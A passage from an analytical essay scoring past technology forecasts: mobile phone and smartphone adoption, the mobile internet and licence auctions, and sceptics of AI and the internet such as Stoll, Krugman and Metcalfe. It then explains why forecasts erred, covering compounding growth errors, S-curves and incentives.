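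Competition mattered more from the mid-1990s, when governments licensed additional operators. Japan gained new operators and let customers buy their own handsets, and the number of subscribers rose 87% in 1995, from 4.3 million to just over 8 million. In the Philippines, where five operators competed and a mobile phone cost less than half as much per month as a landline, the number of subscribers more than doubled that year. Lehman's analysts raised their American forecasts in 1999 partly because lower prices per minute had led customers to talk so much more that their total bills rose.

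Prepaid service also let people get a mobile phone without a contract. Contract customers pay after making calls, so operators had turned away people with poor credit and anyone too young to sign. Prepaid customers pay in advance and can spend as little as they like, which brought in many teenagers and people on low incomes, especially outside the United States. Prepaid service also inflated the count somewhat, because a person with two prepaid cards counts as two subscribers, but double counting can't explain forecasts that were several times too low.

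Forecasters also mistook temporary slowdowns for the end of rapid growth. Kelly noticed that in almost every country growth slowed and then picked up again, as digital networks opened, new operators entered or mobile phones reached ordinary households. In the United States, annual growth fell to 32% in 1992 but rose to 46% in 1993, so any forecast that extended the 1992 slowdown was out of date within two years.

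Some analysts made better forecasts once they considered what a mobile phone could replace. Sheth and Sisodia expected cellular service to become an alternative to the local wired telephone company, and noticed that this was already happening in some of the poorest countries. A 1999 United Nations report predicted that mobile phones would outnumber landlines within a decade, according to *The Development of Cellular Phones*. Mobile phones overtook landlines in 2002.

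### The mobile internet and the licence auctions

By 1999, mobile phones and the internet had both grown faster than analysts expected, and analysts assumed that the mobile internet would too. Blake Bath of Lehman Brothers expected wireless and the internet to combine within two years and grow as explosively as the internet had on computers. He thought that analysts would be "continually revising our estimates higher".

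Europe's first attempt at the mobile internet was WAP, the Wireless Application Protocol, which let phones display simple pages of text that companies had written for small screens. Operators advertised it as the internet on a phone. Users had to wait while the phone dialled a connection, and usually paid by the minute as the pages slowly loaded. Third-generation networks were supposed to solve the speed problem.

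In 1999 the London firm Durlacher predicted that mobile commerce, meaning purchases and paid services on a phone, would reach about €23 billion in Europe in 2003. This would have been almost half of what Americans spent on online retail in 2003, when nearly all online orders were placed from computers. No official statistics measured mobile commerce that year, so the size of the error is unknown. But strategy+business' *Rational Exuberance*, published in about 2003, found that mobile business had "fallen well shy of most expectations".

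The article's explanation was that networks were slow, screens were small, customers were unwilling to pay for each download, and most people who wanted to shop online had a computer. Its survey of 473 firms also found that companies mostly used the technology for their own staff. The medical supplier Ethicon, for example, gave hospitals a handheld scanner for reordering sutures. Few forecasters had promoted this kind of use, but the scanner cut the time needed to place an order by 80%.

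Even this sober article was too optimistic about third-generation networks. It predicted that users would be able to download a two-megabyte file in about five seconds, which requires 3.2 million bits a second. The first European networks usually offered at most 384,000 bits a second, so the download would have taken more than 40 seconds. That was still far less than the three hours the article gave for existing phones.

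European operators had by then spent $105 billion on third-generation licences. The winners in Germany bid €50 billion. To earn even 10% a year on that, they would have needed an extra €5 billion of annual profit, or about €100 from each of the country's 48 million mobile customers. They would also have had to recover the cost of building the new networks.

However, the bids are imperfect evidence of what operators forecast. An established operator that lost an auction risked losing existing customers to rivals with better networks, so it could rationally pay a great deal even if it doubted the predictions about mobile shopping. Prices also depended on the auction rules and the number of bidders. Paul Klemperer, an economist who helped design the British auction, calculated that in 2000 operators paid about €650 per head of population in Britain but only €20 in Switzerland, where four bidders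 competed for four licences. Differences in expected use of the mobile internet are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The auctions are better evidence about returns. Two of the six winners in Germany gave up without running their own third-generation networks. One was a joint venture between Telefónica and Sonera, the Finnish operator whose growing revenue Lehman had cited in 1999 as a sign of data's potential.

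### How many people used mobile data by 2005

The clearest forecast of the number of users came from the investment bank C.E. Unterberg, Towbin at the beginning of 2001. The bank expected 600 million people to use data on their phones within five years, up from about 30 million in 2000, according to a report reprinted in Hill's *#TBT*. Its analyst Jason Tsai said it was too soon for most consumers to use mobile data because the applications, phones and networks were all limited, but he still expected a steep rise to begin in 2001.

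The starting figure shows what the bank meant by data. Far more than 30 million people were already sending text messages in 2000, so it must have meant something closer to internet access. There are several ways to count this at the end of 2005:

- About 50 million people had phones on third-generation networks of the type that European operators were building. By this measure, the forecast was 12 times too high.
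- In Japan alone, a government survey found that 69 million people used the internet on mobile devices, slightly more than used it on computers. Most of them did not have that type of third-generation phone, so the figure of 50 million is too strict.
- The polling firm Ipsos found in a survey of a dozen countries that 28% of mobile phone owners had browsed the internet on a phone. If this were true of all 2.1 billion or so subscribers, the total would be almost 600 million and the forecast would be right.

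The Ipsos figure is too high because the survey concentrated on richer countries and cities and counted people who had tried the mobile internet only once. The true number of regular users was probably between 100 million and 400 million, so the forecast was too high by a factor of 1.5 to 6. Subscriptions to mobile broadband passed 600 million in about 2009, so even by a strict measure the forecast was only three or four years late. The bank's other forecast, of 150 million handheld computers, failed more completely because phones took over what those computers did.

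The forecasters were right about the basic idea, as Japan's experience shows. The operator NTT DoCoMo launched a service called i-mode there in 1999, before it had a third-generation network. DoCoMo charged by the amount of data and collected payments for outside companies through the phone bill. Analysts elsewhere saw i-mode succeed but underestimated how much its success depended on these arrangements.

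In Europe the successful data service was the text message, which needed neither WAP nor a new licence. Lehman's analysts pointed out that Sonera already made 7% of its mobile revenue from text messages, and they expected texts to provide some revenue in America. Evans thought the hard part was imagining that teenagers would conduct their social lives by text.

### The iPhone and the smartphone market

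A smartphone is a phone that can run software from outside companies. In 2007 the leading smartphone operating system was Symbian, which Nokia used, and Microsoft sold a competitor, Windows Mobile. When Apple announced the iPhone, Steve Ballmer, Microsoft's chief executive, told USA Today that there was "no chance" of it getting any significant market share.

In a less quoted part of his remark, Ballmer said Apple might get 2% or 3% of the 1.3 billion phones sold each year, and that he would rather have Microsoft's software on 60%, 70% or 80% of them. He also allowed that Apple might make a lot of money. The iPhone's share of all phones sold was about 2% in 2009 and 3% in 2010, but it rose to 5% in 2011 and about 12% in 2015. Ballmer gave no date, and his figure was right for a time but clearly wrong as a permanent limit. One of his reasons was the $500 price, which Apple cut within months.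 From 2008, American buyers could get an iPhone for $199 with a contract.

His hopes for Microsoft were much further from the truth than his prediction about Apple. Windows never had more than about 4% of annual smartphone sales after 2010.

The research firms Gartner and IDC published detailed forecasts of each operating system's share of smartphone sales. They had good data on current sales and forecast only three to five years ahead.

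| System | Gartner's 2009 forecast for 2012 | Actual share in 2012 | Gartner's 2010 forecast for 2014 | Actual share in 2014 | IDC's 2011 forecast for 2015 | Actual share in 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android (Google) | 14.5% | 66% | 29.6% | 81% | 45.4% | 81% |
| iPhone (Apple) | 13.7% | 19% | 14.9% | 15% | 15.3% | 16% |
| Symbian (Nokia) | 39% | 4% | 30.2% | Almost none | 0.2% | Almost none |
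| Windows (Microsoft) | 12.8% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 3% | 20.9% | 2% |
| BlackBerry | 12.5% | 5% | 11.7% | 1% | 13.7% | Under 1% |

Both firms forecast Apple's share well and nearly everything else badly. Gartner made a bold prediction in its first forecast that Android, which had less than 4% of the market in 2009, would overtake the iPhone. Overall, though, that forecast was only slightly more accurate than assuming that every system would keep its 2009 share. Each later forecast raised Android's predicted share by about 15 percentage points but was still too low.

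Forecasts for Windows phones became less accurate after Nokia announced in February 2011 that it would drop Symbian and adopt Microsoft's system. IDC published its forecast the next month and appears to have assumed that most of Nokia's customers would stay with Nokia. Gartner did much the same in April, when it raised its forecast for Windows' share of 2015 sales to 19.5%. Many of Nokia's customers bought Android phones instead. Phone makers that switched to Android got the system for free, along with a growing choice of apps, while developers had little reason to write apps for the few people who used Windows phones.

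Gartner's 2009 forecast gave the largest share of the 2012 market to a system that had almost disappeared by then, but it was more accurate about the market as a whole. It implied total sales of about 520 million smartphones, less than a quarter below the actual figure of 680 million.

### Scores for each kind of claim

As with online sales, a number within 25% of the actual figure counts as a partial hit.

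| Kind of claim | Claim | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Cellular's future lies with truly portable phones (Jerry Taylor of the phone company MCI, 1984) | Hit |
| Capability | Third-generation networks will download two megabytes in five seconds (strategy+business) | Miss for the first networks |
| Adoption | American subscribers in 1990, 1997 and 2000 (seven forecasts) | Seven misses, 1.4 to 120 times too low |
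| Adoption | Half of Americans by 2002 and 70% by 2007 (Lehman) | Two partial hits |
| Adoption | World subscribers in 2000 (five forecasts from 1995) | Five misses, 2.1 to 3.7 times too low |
| Adoption | 600 million mobile data users by early 2006 (Unterberg, Towbin) | Probable miss, too high |
| Market size | $5.4 billion of American revenue in 1990 (Time) | Partial hit, about 20% too high |
| Market size | €23 billion of European mobile commerce in 2003 (Durlacher) | Miss, size of error unknown |
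| Timing | Mobile phones to outnumber landlines within a decade (United Nations, 1999) | Hit |
| Timing | Explosive growth of the wireless internet within two years (Lehman, 1999) | Hit in Japan, miss elsewhere |
| Winners and returns | No significant market share for the iPhone (Ballmer) | Miss |
| Winners and returns | Symbian to lead smartphone sales in 2012 (Gartner, 2009) | Miss |
| Wider effects | Mobile phones to serve as an alternative to wired networks in poor countries (Sheth and Sisodia) | Hit |

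Apart from the 900,000 forecast, the largest of the seven misses on American subscribers is Porter's, which is about 55 times too low. The other five forecasts are too low by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3.

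## How the sceptics did

Someone who doubted every optimistic forecast would have done well on expert systems and terribly on mobile phones. We can score sceptics and believers by the same rules to find out whether the sceptics forecast better.

### A worst case for AI in 1984

In 1984 the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel called "The Dark Ages of AI" at its conference in Austin, Texas. Drew McDermott of Yale opened it by imagining how badly things could go over the next five years. The table compares the disasters he listed, as recorded in the transcript that McDermott and colleagues published, with the situation in about 1990.

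| What McDermott imagined | Situation by about 1990 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| DARPA's Strategic Computing programme collapses because its vehicles "fail to roll" | DARPA had dropped the vehicle, but its speech research was going well | Partly true |
| The Fifth Generation goes nowhere | ICOT had working machines but no commercial success | Partly true |
| Japan's government immediately gets out of computing | MITI was still paying for ICOT | False |
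| Every start-up fails | Many did, but the best-known ones were still in business | False |
| Texas Instruments, Schlumberger and all other companies lose interest | DEC had 40 expert systems in use by 1988, and DuPont had 100 | False |
| Nobody can get money for anything connected with AI | Money was harder to get but had not run out | Partly true |
| Everybody hurriedly renames their research projects | Many companies had stopped using the AI label | Partly true |

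The counts for DEC and DuPont come from a textbook that Muehlhauser quotes. Time gave a figure of 200 for DuPont, but either number rules out a general loss of interest.

McDermott's scenario would earn 4 of a possible 14 points on Arb Research's scale if it were a forecast, but he offered it as a warning. He told the audience that he did not think the scenario very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". Roughly a milder version did happen, so McDermott deserves credit for seeing the danger, but his actual forecast was too optimistic. Still, one event can't prove that he was wrong to call it unlikely, and he gave no probability.

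The renaming had also begun before any collapse. An audience member from one of the 50 largest American companies said that their four-person AI group was replacing "expert systems" with "knowledge systems" and trying to drop the term "AI". The group wanted to keep their colleagues' expectations down.

### What the other panellists expected

Ron Ohlander of DARPA correctly predicted a shake-out among expert systems companies and makers of AI machines. He also expected the government to sustain its funding and probably increase it. An audience member reminded him that DARPA had severely cut its speech research in the 1970s, after a five-year project came to be seen as a failure. Ohlander said the chances of the same kind of thing happening again were "nil". He was wrong about this, as DARPA later moved money from AI to numerical computing.

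Roger Schank was more worried about large companies. He had noticed that many of their new AI groups consisted of people who had read a book on the subject, and he expected these groups to produce less than their employers hoped. He predicted that company heads would then complain to senior Defense Department officials and research funding would disappear. Some of the groups surely did disappoint, but large companies proved the most durable part of the market, with in-house projects still making up almost two-thirds of American AI activity in about 1993.

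John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon, who had developed XCON, disputed the assumption that disappointed people withdraw their support. He said customers might expect too much of the programs, think a day's training was enough to build one, assume every project would succeed, or believe a finished system would never be wrong. In each case, he thought, they would simply become better informed, and people would try again as long as some projects worked. He also said the list of working systems would be much longer in a few years, and by 1990 there were thousands.

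This was a good forecast about customers, but it left out investors, who had backed vendors that lost money even as the number of users grew.

B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University asked whether AI had been worthwhile and answered, "Yes, yes, and yes." Most of his reasons were intellectual, such as the idea that thinking is a kind of computation. He was more modest about the technology, expecting useful commercial programs to be "10% AI and 90% other" and thinking they might split off from AI. That is roughly what happened when database companies built rules into their products. He predicted an "AI dusk" rather than a winter, with the bubble getting somewhat smaller and less fragile. Chandrasekaran, who was neither a promoter of expert systems nor a sceptic of AI, probably gave the panel's best description of the next ten years, though his "dusk" is too vague to score.

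### The Butler Cox report

A year earlier, Chang, Melamud and Seabrook (1983) had published a much more definite forecast in *Expert Systems*. They worked for Butler Cox, a London consultancy that sold research to large organisations in several European countries. Some subscribers sold computer technology, but most used it and needed to know whether to spend money on expert systems, so Butler Cox had less reason to exaggerate than a firm whose customers were mainly vendors.

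Chang and his co-authors interviewed more than 20 specialists, listed 41 expert systems, and found that only XCON had made a genuine commercial impact. They concluded that expert systems would not "revolutionise data processing during the next five years", that is, by September 1988, and they were clearly right.

Their other forecasts were also good:

- American dominance of AI research and development would last at least another decade. This was probably a hit, since North America still had about two-thirds of the world AI market in 1993, though market share is an imperfect measure of research.
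- Cheaper hardware was "virtually certain". This was a hit, but they expected the savings to come from machines designed for special applications rather than from ordinary computers.
- Some pioneers would benefit substantially in a few specific areas. This was a hit, and an easy one after XCON.
- For two or three years, small systems would be mainly educational, and companies would build them out of curiosity. This is a partial hit at best. In the textbook that Muehlhauser quotes, DuPont's 100 systems were saving an estimated $10 million a year by 1988, or $100,000 each, so small systems could clearly be worth building soon afterwards.

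The main forecast was arguably easy too. Hardly any technology revolutionises a large industry within five years, so somebody who knew nothing about expert systems could have made the same prediction. But Chang and colleagues also gave the right reasons. They wrote that extracting knowledge from specialists was slow, that maintaining a large set of rules was as difficult as writing it, and that there were too few skilled people. INPUT saw similar problems two years later but was still far too optimistic.

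Several AI researchers doubted the method itself. Muehlhauser quotes a 1984 *Fortune* article in which Marvin Minsky and Schank argued that expert systems mostly used programming techniques that were 20 years old and had become practical only because computers were cheaper. They correctly thought that major advances in machine intelligence would need new techniques.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI programming in a 1965 report, well before the expert systems boom. Muehlhauser expected the report to be weak, but after reading it he was impressed and judged its criticisms largely correct. Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant that it was impossible with the programming methods of the time. His argument about those methods has held up well, but anyone who took his words literally would have ruled out things that digital computers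 now do every day.

### Three sceptics of the internet

In February 1995 Clifford Stoll, an astrophysicist who had been online for two decades, published an article in *Newsweek* headlined "The Internet? Bah!" He mocked the prediction that people would soon buy books and newspapers over the internet. According to the extract kept by Elon University, he said the network had no trustworthy way to send money and lacked "a most essential ingredient of capitalism: salespeople". In an interview in the same archive, he said that managers wouldn't connect everyone's desktop computer to the internet. The 1995 Blog (2015) also records his predictions that his telephone would not merge with his computer and that video-on-demand would "remain a dream".

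All of these forecasts were wrong. Stoll made some better points, such as describing the internet as an ocean of unedited data. That was true and still is, but it was an observation about 1995 rather than a forecast. Houston Press gives him some credit for it and also quotes his later description of the article as "my 1995 howler".

Stoll argued in 1995 that shopping would hardly move online at all. Had he said only that it would move slowly, he would have looked sensible for a long time, since online sales were still just 2.5% of American retail ten years later. One of his reasons was the lack of secure payment, which companies had a strong incentive to solve. The other assumed that people wanted salespeople. He was also judging the internet just before it became much easier to use. *Re-reading Clifford Stoll's 1995 Internet predictions* (WJC, 2018) points out that Stoll wrote little about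 the World Wide Web in his book from the same year.

In a December 1995 *InfoWorld* column preserved by Elon University, Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of the Ethernet networking standard, wrote that the internet would "in 1996 catastrophically collapse". He expected security breaches and too much traffic, among other problems. He repeated the forecast in a March 1996 column, reproduced in *Metcalfe reiterates Inet collapse theory* (Khare, 1996), but described himself as optimistic about the internet in the long run.

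The internet did not collapse. In April 1997, in front of about 1,000 people at a web conference, Metcalfe ate the column in which he had forecast that it would. *Eating My Collapse Column* (Metcalfe, 1997) defines a collapse as a "gigalapse", a single outage in which users lose a billion hours. In the largest outage of 1996, at the online service AOL, users lost 118 million hours. By that definition, his forecast was at least 8.5 times too high, a log error of 0.93.

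A billion hours was a very high threshold for an internet of that size. The market research firm IDC counted 8 million active web users in 1995, and all of them would have had to lose their connections for more than five days to reach it. The number of users grew quickly in 1996, and many people used the internet only for e-mail, but even several times as many users would have had to go without service for a day or more. A lower threshold would hardly have made the forecast correct, because an outage at one company does not amount to a catastrophic collapse of the internet.

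The economist Paul Krugman made the most quoted sceptical forecast of the boom. In *Why most economists' predictions are wrong*, Krugman (1998) wrote that the internet's growth would "slow drastically" because "most people have nothing to say to each other". He also predicted that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. The growth forecast was wrong, since the number of users rose about tenfold between early 1998 and 2005.

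BloombergQuint's *Paul Krugman Got Something Very Right About the Internet, the Fax Machine* argues that Krugman's prediction about the internet's economic effects is easier to defend than his prediction that the internet would peter out. Krugman made a similar case 25 years after the original forecast. He admitted he had been wrong about the internet petering out, but wrote that the sceptics had won the argument about its economic effects "hands down". Productivity figures showed no great boom over those 25 years. He also asked whether broadband had really made more difference to households than the washing machine.

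This is a reasonable argument against people who said the internet would change everything, but a weaker defence of the 1998 forecast, which compared the internet with the fax machine, not the washing machine. The forecast also set a deadline of 2005. The productivity boom had only just ended then, so it had not become clear that the internet was unimportant. The forecast was therefore wrong by its own deadline, although nobody knows exactly how much of the productivity growth came from the internet, or how much the fax machine ever contributed.

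The same article made five other forecasts, which people quote less often:

- Productivity growth would drop sharply in 1998. This was a miss, and Krugman has since said so, according to Econlib (2014).
- Inflation would probably exceed 3% in 1999. American consumer prices rose by about 2.2% on average that year, so this was a miss too. Econlib (2010) says that inflation never went above 4%, but Krugman mentioned that figure only as what might happen with some bad luck.
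- Americans would lose their sense of economic and technological triumph within two or three years. The share crash and a mild recession followed on schedule, but nobody can easily measure a national mood, so this is a partial hit at best.
- The number of jobs for IT specialists would slow and then fall, and by 2008 the phrase "information economy" would sound silly. Jobs did fall for a while after the crash but had recovered by 2008. This is also a partial hit at best.
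- There would be a shortage of raw materials, with sharp rises in oil or food prices, within 20 years. This was a hit, because both rose steeply in 2007 and 2008.

Krugman's pessimism came from checking the 100 innovations that the futurist Herman Kahn had considered very likely in 1967. He found that only about a third had appeared, and concluded that technology generally disappoints. But he also noticed that Kahn's successes were mainly in information processing, so his own evidence gave him little reason to expect the internet to disappoint.

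Krugman later called the article a throwaway piece and said he didn't remember writing it. In 2013 he seems to have confused it with a playful essay for the *New York Times* magazine. Snopes found that that essay did not contain the line about the fax machine.

### Greenspan and the price of shares

On 5 December 1996 Alan Greenspan, the head of the US central bank, asked in his speech *The Challenge of Central Banking in a Democratic Society*, "how do we know when irrational exuberance has unduly escalated asset values" (Greenspan, 1996). This was a question with no price or date, so it can't be scored as a forecast, but investors treated it as a warning. According to The Economic Historian's *The Narrative Life of a Bubble*, share prices fell from Tokyo to New York, but recovered and rose to new records over the next few months.

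The Nasdaq was at about 1,300 on the day of Greenspan's speech (Mark, 2026, *Greenspan called it irrational exuberance. The Nasdaq quadrupled anyway*). Suppose one investor left $100 in the index that day, while another sold $100 worth and kept the money in cash earning 4% a year.

| Date | Nasdaq | Left in the Nasdaq | Sold and kept in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 1996 | About 1,300 | $100 | $100 |
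| July 1997 | Above 1,500 | More than $115 | $102 |
| 10 March 2000 | 5,132 | $395 | $114 |
| 23 September 2002 | 1,185 | $91 | $126 |

The figures leave out dividends, which were small for most Nasdaq companies. The seller came out ahead, but only after more than five years, during which the other investor's money at one point almost quadrupled. To gain much from selling, the seller also had to buy back near the bottom, and Greenspan's speech gave no guidance on when to do that.

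The warning was less useful for the wider market. The S&P 500 stood at about 744 on the day of the speech and at 880 at the end of 2002, after three years of falling prices. By then, $100 left in the index would have grown to $118 plus dividends, compared with about $127 in cash. Dividends would have closed most of the gap, so selling made very little difference even at a date that favours the warning.

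Optimists also sometimes forecast too low. The strategist Laszlo Birinyi predicted that the Nasdaq would reach 2,800 by the end of 1999, and few people believed him. It was above 4,000 by then, so his forecast ratio was about 0.7. The Nasdaq had already passed 1,500 by July 1997. An investor who shared his optimism then and held until the end of 1999 would have more than doubled their money, but would also have needed to know when to sell.

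### Does the kind of doubt matter?

The next table sorts the main sceptics, including some from the earlier booms, by whether they doubted a method, a promised date, a share price or a whole technology. It has a separate category for people who predicted a collapse by a particular date.

| What they doubted or predicted | Sceptic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Minsky and Schank on expert systems, 1984 | Right |
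| Method | Dreyfus on AI programming, 1965 | Largely right |
| Promised date | McCarthy on the Fifth Generation, 1983 | Right |
| Promised date | Butler Cox on expert systems, 1983 | Right |
| Price | Greenspan on shares, 1996 | Not a forecast, and years early as a signal to sell |
| Price | Doug Cliggott on the S&P 500, 2001 | Right about the fall, 8% too high |
| Whole technology | Stoll on the internet, 1995 | Mostly wrong |
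| Whole technology | Krugman on the internet, 1998 | Mostly wrong |
| Collapse by a date | Metcalfe on the internet, 1995 | Wrong |
| Collapse by a date | Forrester on online-only shops, 2000 | Probably wrong |

Sceptics who doubted a method or a promised date were right in all four cases. Those who doubted prices had a mixed record, and those who doubted a whole technology or predicted a collapse by a given date did badly. Steve Ballmer's dismissal of the iPhone would be another failure, though he doubted one product rather than smartphones in general.

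Ten cases, not chosen at random, are far too few to establish a rule. All four successful doubts about methods and dates concern AI before 1990, when most of the ambitious promises failed, while both doubts about a whole technology concern the internet, which succeeded. So we can't tell from the table whether Stoll did worse than McCarthy because his doubt was broader or because he picked the wrong technology. Some of the companies that lent engineers to ICOT had expected the whole project to become an embarrassment, and they were mostly right. Forecasters who thought few Americans would have a mobile phone by 1990 or 2000 were in effect doubting how soon the technology would spread, and they were repeatedly wrong.

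A better argument for narrow doubts than counting cases is that they require less foresight. A sceptic who says that one method won't work has to understand that method, but one who says that a whole technology will never matter has to be right about every method, price and use that anyone might later think of. Stoll could see in 1995 that people had no good way to pay online, but he couldn't examine payment systems that companies hadn't built yet.

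Denying that a technology will arrive by a promised date is easier than predicting a collapse, because there are many ways to miss a date. McCarthy would be right if common-sense reasoning failed to arrive on schedule for any reason, while Metcalfe needed one particular disaster to happen within 13 months.

Sceptics probably also did better as a group than their reputation suggests, because people remember the spectacular failures. Poynter (2015) republished a piece on the 20th anniversary of Stoll's article that called the article "something of an online cult classic". People are less likely to quote consultants who correctly told managers not to expect a revolution within five years.

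## Why the forecasts went wrong

Forecasters expected too much of expert systems and too little of mobile phones, and their forecasts of online shopping went from too low to too high between 1997 and 1999. Several specific mistakes explain much of this error, some by pushing forecasts up and others by pushing them down. A general habit of exaggeration can't explain the forecasts that were too low.

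### Small errors in the growth rate

Suppose a forecaster expects a market to grow by 50% a year, but it grows by 30%, which is still fast. After five years, the market is 3.7 times its starting size instead of the predicted 7.6 times, so the forecast is about double the actual figure. After ten years, the forecast is about four times the actual figure.

forecast ratio = ((1 + forecast growth) ÷ (1 + actual growth))^years

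The log error grows by the same amount each year, about 0.06 in this example. Internet traffic was doubling every year, not every 100 days as claimed, so the log error of that claim grew by 0.8 a year.

Compounding errors in the assumed growth rate fit the expert systems boom best. INPUT expected the AI market to grow by 50% a year, but it grew by about 28%, a difference large enough to make a five-year forecast 2.2 times too high. Compounding can also make forecasts too low. Ericsson expected the number of mobile subscribers to grow by 36% a year, but it grew by more than 50%, and Ericsson's forecast for 2000 was less than half the actual figure.

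Compounding magnifies an error in the growth rate but doesn't explain why the forecaster chose the wrong rate. It also doesn't explain mistakes in the starting figure, which caused most of the error in Harmon's forecast for mid-sized expert system tools and Forrester's 2008 forecast of online sales.

### Early data and the S-curve

Adoption can't grow by a steady percentage forever, because a product eventually runs out of new users. Forecasters often assume an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, steepens and then levels off. The usual formula is the logistic:

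users at time t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

K is the ceiling, or the number of eventual users, r is the initial growth rate, m is the date when half of those users have adopted the product, and e is about 2.718. The growth rate at any moment equals r multiplied by the share of eventual users who have not yet adopted the product, so the ceiling hardly affects the growth rate at first.

The table shows two imaginary products. Each starts with 0.1% of the population and initially grows by about 50% a year (r = 0.405), but one levels off at 10% of the population and the other at 90%.

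| Year | Users if the ceiling is 10% | Users if the ceiling is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 2 | 0.22% | 0.22% |
| 4 | 0.49% | 0.50% |
| 10 | 3.7% | 5.4% |
| 15 | 8.2% | 29% |
| 20 | 9.7% | 71% |

After four years, the two products differ by less than 4%. Real counts are much less precise, and Harmon and Ovum disagreed by a factor of two about the previous year's sales of expert system tools. A forecaster with four years of data therefore has to choose the ceiling by guessing who will want the product. This explanation fits mobile phones best, because forecasters guessed that only business people would want one.

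Later data can mislead as well. If the number of American mobile subscribers had been growing by 50% a year before growth fell to 32% in 1992, the logistic formula would imply that the market had reached about a third of its ceiling. With 13 million subscribers in mid-1993, that would put the ceiling at roughly 40 million, but there were 109 million by 2000. The slowdown was temporary, but the formula assumes that the growth rate never recovers once it falls.

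The S-curve is less useful for explaining why forecasts of online shopping were wrong. Online sales grew more slowly after 2000 than Forrester expected, but they were far from a ceiling, since their share of American retail rose from about 1% to 17%.

### Holding price and quality fixed

In 1984 *Fortune* expected nearly a million American mobile subscribers by 1990 even if prices stayed at their introductory level. There were 5.3 million, by which time the price of a car phone had fallen by about four-fifths. A forecaster who wants to allow for falling prices needs to know how strongly buyers respond to them, which economists call the price elasticity of demand. If it is constant:

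new number of buyers ÷ old number = (old price ÷ new price)^elasticity

Cutting the price to a fifth brings in five times as many buyers if the elasticity is 1, and about 11 times as many if it is 1.5. So even someone who predicted the price of a car phone exactly could have been wrong about the number of buyers by a factor of two. *Fortune*'s figures fit an elasticity of about 1, though cheaper calls and better coverage also attracted customers.

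Forrester's explanation for its low early forecasts of online shopping, that computers and internet access had become unexpectedly cheap, is of the same kind.

The same mistake can make a forecast too high if the forecaster assumes that a competitor's product won't improve. Suppose a Lisp machine runs AI programs four times as fast as an ordinary workstation, and ordinary workstations double in speed every two years. By the time a customer has spent three years building a major expert system on the Lisp machine, the machine will be only 1.4 times as fast as a new workstation, and after four years the two will be equally fast. ICOT's special-purpose machines had the same problem.

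### The cost of fitting a technology into an organisation

A company that buys a new technology usually has to change how it works before it gains much. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) cites the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric power in 1990. Many factory owners first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the old shafts and belts. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work. These changes took decades.

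Forecasters can easily underestimate such costs because they don't appear in the price of the product. Suppose a program costs $200,000 and saves $100,000 a year, so it pays for itself in two years. If the buyer must also spend $300,000 on connecting it to existing data and retraining staff, and the savings start two years late, the program takes seven years to pay for itself. Many managers would approve a project that pays for itself in two years but reject one that takes seven.

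Forecasts went wrong partly because they underestimated the cost of using the technology. Expert systems are the clearest case, since customers such as DEC had to keep paying staff to maintain the rules. Online shops had to build warehouses and delivery systems. In Maryland Today's *Exploring Bubble Trouble*, Brent Goldfarb says the results of the 1999 Christmas season made it clear that selling online did not yet make sense for some firms. eToys, for example, lost heavily that season despite growing sales.

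Mobile phones needed very little coordinated change, since one person could buy one and immediately call anyone with a telephone. This is probably partly why forecasts for mobile phones were too low when so many others were too high. The mobile internet did need operators, handset makers and outside companies to change together. DoCoMo managed to organise this in Japan, but in Europe the forecasts were too high.

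### Who paid for forecasts and who was quoted

Henry Blodget's e-mails are still the best direct evidence that incentives distorted forecasts, but they concern ratings of particular companies, not forecasts of market size. The banks had a clear motive. Goldfarb and Kirsch note that Wall Street firms earned a cut when a company first sold shares to the public, and did well for a time whether or not the company had a sound business.

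There is only indirect evidence that market forecasters shaped their predictions to please their customers. Butler Cox, whose customers were mostly computer users, forecast expert systems far more accurately than Arthur D. Little, which sold consulting on them. The difference fits that idea, but two firms are very little evidence, and Butler Cox was answering an easier question.

Other comparisons count against the incentive explanation. Ericsson and Motorola forecast too few mobile subscribers even though they sold the equipment. Forrester and Jupiter were in the same business, but Jupiter was consistently closer. Forrester's and Jupiter's forecasts also went from too low to too high without any obvious change in who bought the forecasts. Incentives may have made some errors larger, but they can't explain the direction of the errors across all four booms.

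Choosing which forecast to quote can distort the record even if every forecaster is honest. eMarketer collected eight forecasts of online sales in 2004. Their median was about 2.5 times too high, but Keenan Vision's was eight times too high. A reporter who chose Keenan Vision's because it was striking would have given readers an error more than three times as large as the median's. Nobody seems to have measured how often reporters did this.

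### Forecasts that affected the outcome

Forecasts can change what happens because investors and governments act on them. A forecast of rapid growth can attract the money that pays for the growth. Blodget's target for Amazon helped push up its share price, and advertising that investors paid for may have raised online sales for a while. INFORMS's *A study of 175 years of stock market activity* (2018) argues that innovating companies may be able to raise capital on better terms during a bubble.

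A correct forecast of adoption can still lead to a bad forecast of returns, which can ruin investors. Suppose a route between two cities will need 100 units of network capacity, and five companies all forecast this correctly. If each hopes to win 40% of the market and builds enough to serve it, together they will build 200 units. Something like this happened with optical fibre, although those companies also overestimated demand.

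Forecasts can also affect rivals. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's warning about Japan provoked a response in America, and the forecast of 900,000 mobile subscribers, which was far too low, helped Craig McCaw.

These effects are hard to measure because nobody can rerun the 1990s without the stories. Chen, Bredin and Potì (2023), in *Bubbles Talk*, measured features of financial news such as its volume, tone and concentration on a few topics. Most of these features helped to predict statistical measures of a bubble, and including them in models improved predictions on new data. But *Bubbles Talk* doesn't claim that the stories caused the bubbles, and rising prices also produce excited news.

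### Goldfarb and Kirsch's theory of bubbles

Most new technologies attract optimistic stories, but Goldfarb and Kirsch set out to explain why only some produce a stock market bubble. They based their theory on 58 innovations and tested it on another 30, which together make up the 88 technologies their publisher cites.

They call any large rise and fall in prices a "boom and bust episode". It counts as a bubble only if many inexperienced investors came in and there was an identifiable story behind their enthusiasm. Four factors make a bubble more likely:

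- Uncertainty about who will profit, and how. In the early 1920s nobody knew whether the money in radio would come from broadcasting or from selling sets, and some department stores ran stations just to attract shoppers. Investors could support whichever idea they liked, and all of them pushed up the price of the sector.
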